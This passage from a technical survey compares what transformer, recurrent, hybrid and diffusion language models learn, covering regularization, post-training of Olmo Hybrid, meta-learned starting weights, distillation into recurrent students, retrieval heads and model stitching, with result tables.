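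Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with about 600 million weights for 120 passes through 3 billion tokens and compared their average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.83 |
| Next-token prediction with randomly hidden input tokens | 47.98 |
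| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token prediction with stronger weight decay | 49.95 |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | 51.30 |

Hiding input tokens gave almost all of diffusion's benefit without changing what the model had to predict. Two standard remedies for overfitting did even better: weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Much of diffusion's advantage on repeated data may therefore come from preventing overfitting rather than from a preference for different functions.

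The two studies reached different conclusions about hiding input tokens, possibly because their methods differed. Gao and colleagues drew a new ratio between 0 and 1 for each text and trained a larger model for longer, while Prabhudesai and colleagues tried only a few fixed ratios. Neither study measured the KL divergence between the two kinds of model, so the results show which kind predicts better but not how much the two kinds' predictions differ.

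In a small study, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories and compared 1,000 samples from each. The next-token model's stories were fluent, but 99.8% of them began with the word "Once". The diffusion model's stories had more grammatical errors but much more varied openings. The first five words were unique in 93.4% of its samples, compared with 3.3% of the next-token model's.

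Vicentino attributes the contrast to the order in which the models generate text, but the sampling methods also differed. The next-token model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. If "Once" alone had 90%, this method would choose it every time. The diffusion model used a higher starting temperature and a penalty for repetition. It also had 32% more weights, and each model had only one seed. Past the opening, the samples were about equally varied by most measures, so the contrast is weak evidence about the functions the two models learned.

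Changing how a transformer generates text can also change what it can compute. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a diffusion model whose number of steps grows logarithmically with input length can solve a class of problems that includes tracking five swapped objects.

### Post-training Olmo Hybrid

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. If two architectures learned the same function in pretraining, the same post-training should affect them similarly.

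Merrill and colleagues applied the Olmo 3 recipe to Olmo Hybrid as a proof of concept. The Interconnects article on the model describes the results as mixed. Compared with the post-trained Olmo 3, the hybrid scored substantially higher on knowledge tests and substantially lower on extended reasoning, where a model writes out a long chain of steps before answering. The hybrid's lead after pretraining therefore did not carry over to every skill.

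The team's best guess is that the hybrid is a "sufficiently different student model", which may need examples from a different teacher. The team developed its recipe on transformers and expects better results from adapting the data to the hybrid. On this account, the losses in reasoning come from the combination of architecture and recipe, because the architecture changed how the model learns from a given set of examples, and different examples could reduce them.

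Two other explanations remain possible. The base models also differed in pretraining data and mid-training, so they might have responded differently even with the same architecture. The software could also be the cause. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the team turned off two optimizations in vLLM, the program that ran the model, and the team also stored the recurrent state at higher numerical precision. Small numerical errors have more steps to build up over long chains of reasoning, although the article doesn't say that this caused the losses. A fairer test would develop one recipe for each architecture, apply both recipes to both models and repeat the runs with several seeds.

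### Reinforcement learning and the starting model

Reinforcement learning gives weaker theoretical grounds for convergence than next-token prediction. If the only goal is a high reward, any model that always gives a correct answer is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $q_0$. With reward $R(y)$ for answer $y$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the training objective becomes

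$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

This has a unique best solution:

$$q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. For example, if a transformer gives one correct proof three times the probability of another and a hybrid gives them equal probability, perfect training would preserve that difference between the models. Each model also learns from its own answers, so the training text would differ even if the prompts were the same.

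The Olmo models don't yet provide a clean test of this. Recurrent layers use less memory, which should make reinforcement learning more efficient, since much of the computation goes into generating long answers. But the hybrid depended on less mature software, and the settings that kept it numerically stable also slowed it down. The Interconnects article reports that reinforcement learning took more compute for the 7-billion-parameter hybrid than for the transformer of the same size. With the same amount of compute, the hybrid would therefore have received less training.

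## Whether starting weights and imitation remove the differences

When two architectures learn different functions from the same data, one of them may be unable to represent the function the other learned, or ordinary training may fail to find it. Researchers can separate these explanations by helping the weaker network without changing its architecture. They have tried giving it better starting weights and training it to imitate a network that already has the missing skill.

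### Learning the starting weights

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared LSTMs, transformers, convolutional networks (CNNs) and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feedforward networks. They used meta-learning, a procedure that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks of a given kind quickly. It repeats four steps:

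1. The network receives a few labelled examples of a small task.
2. It takes one training step from its starting weights $\theta$, which gives the new weights $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$. Here $\alpha$ holds a separate step size for each weight.
3. The researchers measure the loss of $\theta'$ on other examples of the same task.
4. They adjust $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to reduce that loss, then move on to new tasks.

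They tried 16 combinations of depth and width for each architecture and repeated the search with ten seeds. As a control, they trained the same networks from random starting weights.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In concept learning, the network had to work out a rule such as "red and big" from five labelled objects. In the character task, it had to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. In the remainder task, it saw 20 noisy examples of numbers and their remainders after division by an unknown divisor, and had to predict the remainders of other numbers. The table shows results for inputs presented as images. Networks that started from random weights had 200 training steps, or 10 on the remainder task, where they soon began to overfit.

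| Task | Starting weights | MLP | CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (accuracy, %) | Random | 63.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| | Meta-learned | 82.3 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Characters (accuracy, %) | Random | 28.5 | 73.6 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| | Meta-learned | 75.3 | 94.9 | 26.0 | 89.6 |
| Remainders, similar divisors (squared error) | Random | 35.1 | 35.4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| | Meta-learned | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
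| Remainders, larger divisors (squared error) | Random | 60.1 | 55.9 | 57.6 | 49.5 |
| | Meta-learned | 62.3 | 65.6 | 89.4 | 79.6 |

Meta-learning cut the gap between the best and worst architecture on concepts from 8.2 points to 3.5. On characters, the transformer rose from 12% to 90%, so its low score from random starting weights wasn't due to a limit on what it can represent. But the LSTM reached only 26%, so the gap did not shrink (65 points before and 69 after). Either small LSTMs can't do the task well or meta-learning failed to find the right starting weights for them.

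Every architecture failed on remainders when the divisors were far from those in meta-training. In the "similar" condition, meta-training used odd divisors up to 40 and the test used even ones. In the "larger" condition, meta-training used divisors from 1 to 20 and the test used 21 to 40. Bencomo and colleagues plotted an LSTM that kept fitting curves that looked like remainders for the smaller divisors, even when the examples clearly didn't match them. The meta-learned weights did worse here than random ones. Meta-training seems to have replaced the architecture's weak biases with strong biases toward the meta-training tasks.

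The architecture also mattered more when meta-training was less varied. After meta-training only on ancient alphabets, the CNN still classified 90% of the characters correctly, while the transformer's accuracy fell to 55%.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. That fits their results on familiar kinds of task, but meta-learning also trained the networks on thousands of extra tasks, and the starting weights store what they learned. The networks were tiny (at most 64 units wide, except for the CNNs), and none was a language model. The experiment compared the networks' accuracy, not their individual predictions.

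### Training on a teacher's probabilities

Distillation gives a network more direct help. A student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained teacher. In the earlier example, ordinary training shows the network only that "Anna" came after "thanked". A teacher also shows it that "her" deserved a probability of 0.3 and "everyone" 0.1. With teacher $p_T$ and student $q$, the loss is

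$$L_{\text{distill}} = \sum_c P(c)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

This is the second part of the next-token loss derived earlier, with the teacher's distribution in place of the true one. Its minimum is zero, so the remaining loss measures exactly how far the student's function is from the teacher's on the texts used.

Most recent work uses distillation to convert a finished transformer into a more efficient recurrent model. MOHAWK, a 2024 method, does this in three stages, summarized in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026). The first stage trains each recurrent layer so that its implicit attention weights match the transformer's. The second matches the outputs of each block of layers. In the third, the recurrent model takes over the transformer's remaining weights and learns to match its output probabilities.

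Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, made the process much cheaper. They copied all the teacher's weights that had a counterpart in the student, including those that compute queries, keys and values. They then trained the new recurrent layers on 100 million tokens to match the outputs of the attention layers they replaced, and trained the whole student on 250 to 700 million tokens to match the teacher's probabilities. They finished with a short stage of training on longer texts. The whole conversion used less than 0.005% of the number of tokens used to train the teacher, and converting a model with 72 billion weights cost under 2,000 US dollars.

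*The Mamba in the Llama* is another 2024 method, designed for hybrids. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model made from Llama 3.1 with MOHAWK. The table compares conversions using the papers' figures. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%.

| Conversion | Training tokens | Attention kept | Teacher's MMLU (%) | Student's MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK, 1.3B weights | 3–5 billion | None | 41.8 | 24.2 |
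| *The Mamba in the Llama*, 8B | 20 billion | None | 63.9 | 45.2 |
| *The Mamba in the Llama*, 8B | 20 billion | Half | 63.9 | 55.7 |
| Llamba, 8B | 8–12 billion | None | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| RADLADS, 7B | 350–700 million | None | 71.7 | 68.2 |

The teachers differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. It does show that the low early scores were not due to a general limit of recurrent networks.

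### Skills that survive conversion

A high MMLU score can hide large losses elsewhere. These are the results for versions of the 7-billion-parameter RADLADS student and its teacher, Qwen2.5.

| Test | Teacher | Recurrent student |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.9 | 61.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 79.9 | 50.0 |
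| Long texts (RULER, 16,000 tokens) | 69.7 | 16.5 |

The student kept the teacher's knowledge but lost much of its ability to do long calculations and use long texts. In a similar conversion of Qwen3-8B, raising the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens increased the teacher's score on a mathematics test from 41.4% to 59.9%, but the student's only from 25.9% to 27.6%.

These losses seem to come from replacing attention with recurrence, rather than from distillation itself. Goldstein and colleagues also used their distillation procedure to convert a related Qwen3 model to Softpick, a different form of attention. That student scored 85.7% on GSM8K, against its teacher's 86.1%, and slightly outscored the teacher on programming. However, the teachers were not identical across these experiments.

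Some of the losses may also come from the training text. When Goldstein and colleagues converted a reasoning model using web text alone, the student fell into repetitive loops. Replacing a tenth of the text with worked reasoning examples stopped the loops. According to *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), conversion on ordinary pretraining text may also weaken behaviour that matters for safety, namely the instruction-following and alignment that a model acquired in post-training, and existing methods for making hybrids share this weakness.

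Conversions that keep some attention can preserve more of the original model's abilities. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaced 75% of the attention layers in two transformers with Gated DeltaNet and reports that long-context retrieval and reasoning can survive. But the remaining attention layers may be doing the retrieval, so this result is weak evidence about what a purely recurrent network can represent.

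### What imitation proves

A successful conversion proves that the student's architecture can represent a function close to the teacher's, because the converted model is an example of one. If $F_A$ is the set of functions that the architecture can compute at that size, then

$$\min_{q' \in F_A} \sum_c P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q') \;\le\; \sum_c P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q)$$

for any student $q$ that training has produced. The right-hand side is the student's measured distance from the teacher. The left-hand side is the smallest distance possible, and it can't be larger. A failed conversion proves much less, since a better student might exist that training didn't find. Only a separate argument, such as the counting bound on copying, can rule that out.

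The proof applies only to the texts included in the average. A student that matches its teacher on passages of 512 tokens may differ from it on passages of 16,000. Goldstein and colleagues report benchmark scores but not the remaining KL divergence. Their results therefore show that a recurrent network can have many of the teacher's skills, but they don't show how closely it can match the teacher's predictions.

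The same network might not find this function if it started from random weights and learned from ordinary text. The converted student starts with most of the teacher's weights, including the feedforward layers, where Goldstein and colleagues think most factual knowledge is stored. It also learns from the teacher's full probabilities and internal vectors, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Distillation penalizes every difference from the teacher, so it trains the student to copy even the teacher's particular mistakes. A network trained only to predict text could do so as well as the teacher while making different mistakes.

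Two of Goldstein and colleagues' failed variants show how much this help matters. When they skipped the stage that matches the attention outputs, the loss levelled off at a higher value, and longer training didn't fix it. The architecture, the teacher and the final objective were the same, so the network could represent the better function, but training did not reach it. When they gave the query, key, value and output matrices random weights instead of the teacher's, the student was consistently worse, though still reasonably good. Both variants kept the teacher's feedforward layers, so neither was close to training from scratch.

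Some evidence suggests that a recurrent network can acquire a missing skill without a teacher or copied weights. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the training text and the loss to encourage recall. They found that the two changes together closed the gap to an ordinary transformer on rare word pairs last seen at least 512 tokens earlier. However, that transformer had only standard training, and the same changes might have improved it too.

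### Heads that gather and aggregate

The skills that recurrent models lose may depend on only a few parts of the network. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced the ability to choose the right letter in MMLU to two kinds of head (parallel units within a layer that move information between positions). A *gather head* collects the content of each answer option at its last token, usually the line break. At the end of the prompt, an *aggregate head* in a later layer then selects from these summaries the one that fits the question.

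To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B until just before its MMLU score collapsed. They kept one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model had lost much of its knowledge but still scored 66% on MMLU.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU (%) | Knowledge tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| Aggregate only | 24.4 | 39.2 |
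| Gather only | 25.6 | 39.2 |

Removing either head left the model guessing letters but didn't affect its other scores. The intact model has more redundancy. Removing its ten most important retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 62%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 38%, while its average on the knowledge tests dropped by less than four points.

Recurrent models use the same method but less precisely. Bick and colleagues studied Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba model trained without a transformer teacher, using the implicit attention weights of their recurrent layers. They reduced each model in the same way and blocked every connection not needed for gathering or aggregating. The MMLU scores stayed the same, but the recurrent heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, so the models needed more heads. One aggregate head gave the reduced Llama 98% of its full score,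 while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

To test whether these heads explain the gap between the architectures, Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each recurrent layer separately to match the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put back one original attention layer at a time without further training. Most replacements made little difference or made performance worse, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring just one aggregate head from that layer raised it to 44%.

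The finished Llamba, whose layers were also trained together, scores about 61% on MMLU with no attention at all. Most of the layer-by-layer version's deficit therefore came from incomplete training, not from a limit on how well recurrent layers can aggregate. The finished Llamba still does much worse than Llama at extracting facts from web pages. On SWDE, which tests this skill, it scored 20% and Llama scored 91%.

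The finding also helps explain why converted models can seem to lose knowledge. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes a converted model with 0.6 billion weights that had lost the link between its knowledge and the answer letters. It warns that perplexity is a misleading measure of this kind of damage.

### Keeping ten attention heads

If a few attention heads do most of the retrieval, a transformer converted to a recurrent network should need to keep only those heads. Bick and colleagues (2026) switched off a transformer's attention heads one at a time and measured how much worse it became at looking up values in an artificial dictionary. They kept the heads that mattered most in this test, replaced the rest with recurrent ones and trained the resulting model by distillation. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 512 attention heads.

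| Test | No heads kept | 10 heads kept | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (average of six tests) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| LAMBADA | 50.7 | 54.2 | 60.1 |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| GSM8K | 25.1 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| SWDE | 27.7 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Dictionary lookup | 13.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

On the five tests that depend on retrieval, the student with no attention heads reached 49% of the teacher's average, and the student with ten reached 95%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on dictionary lookup, one of the five tests. Without that test, the figures are 66% and 93%. The improvement on SWDE is still large. Keeping more than ten heads added little.

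The result suggests that these recurrent students differ from their teacher mainly in a small set of operations. It doesn't show that ten heads would be enough in a model trained from scratch. The teacher had already learned which heads should retrieve and what information the other layers should pass to them, and the students inherited both.

### Joining a recurrent network to a transformer

Another way to test whether two models have compatible functions is to run the first layers of one and the remaining layers of the other. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, did this with two instruction-trained models, one recurrent (RWKV) and one a transformer (Pythia). They left both models' weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small network that translates between their internal vectors. The adapter encodes the vectors $x_A$ and $x_B$ of the two models for the same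 token as $z_A$ and $z_B$ in a shared space, and has a decoder for each model. Leaving out some noise added during training, its loss is

$$\|D_A(z_A) - x_A\|^2 + \|D_B(z_B) - x_B\|^2 + \|z_A - z_B\|^2$$

The first two terms train each decoder to recover its own model's vector, and the third brings the two encodings closer together. To convert a vector from one model to the other, the adapter encodes it with the first model's encoder and decodes it with the second model's decoder. The adapter has 1.9% as many weights as the two models combined.

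| Model | ARC-Easy (%) | Science questions, SciQ (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3 | 81.0 | 16.2 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 RWKV layers | 62.2 | 69.2 | 45.0 |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 Pythia layers | 59.6 | 70.9 | 93.9 |
| 17 RWKV layers, then 15 Pythia layers | 48.6 | 54.5 | not given |

All the combinations beat guessing (about 25%) by a wide margin. Stopping Pythia after its first five layers gave only 27% and 31% on the two tests, so the RWKV layers in the first combination raised its accuracy. But none of the combinations matched Pythia, and their predictions on Wikipedia text were poor. A perplexity of 45.0 instead of 11.3 means a loss about 1.4 nats higher.

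Part of this drop in performance comes from the adapter, which learned only from short instructions and answers. A linear map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the first combination's perplexity to 21.7, about 0.65 nats worse than RWKV alone. Joining two transformers also raises the loss. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to join transformers of different sizes from the same family. The joined models' losses were 0.2 to 0.9 nats higher than the loss of the model supplying the final layers. The 0.65-nat increase from joining RWKV and Pythia falls within this range, but the studies used different texts, layers and model sizes.

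Kotama and colleagues chose favourable conditions, since the two models share a tokenizer, have the same number of layers and width, and were trained on the Pile before their instruction training. The researchers trained only one adapter and did not test a pair of models from the same family. They also cite earlier work that successfully joined networks trained on unrelated data, such as images and birdsong. A working connection therefore shows that one model's vectors contain information the other can use after translation, but not that the two models learned the same function.
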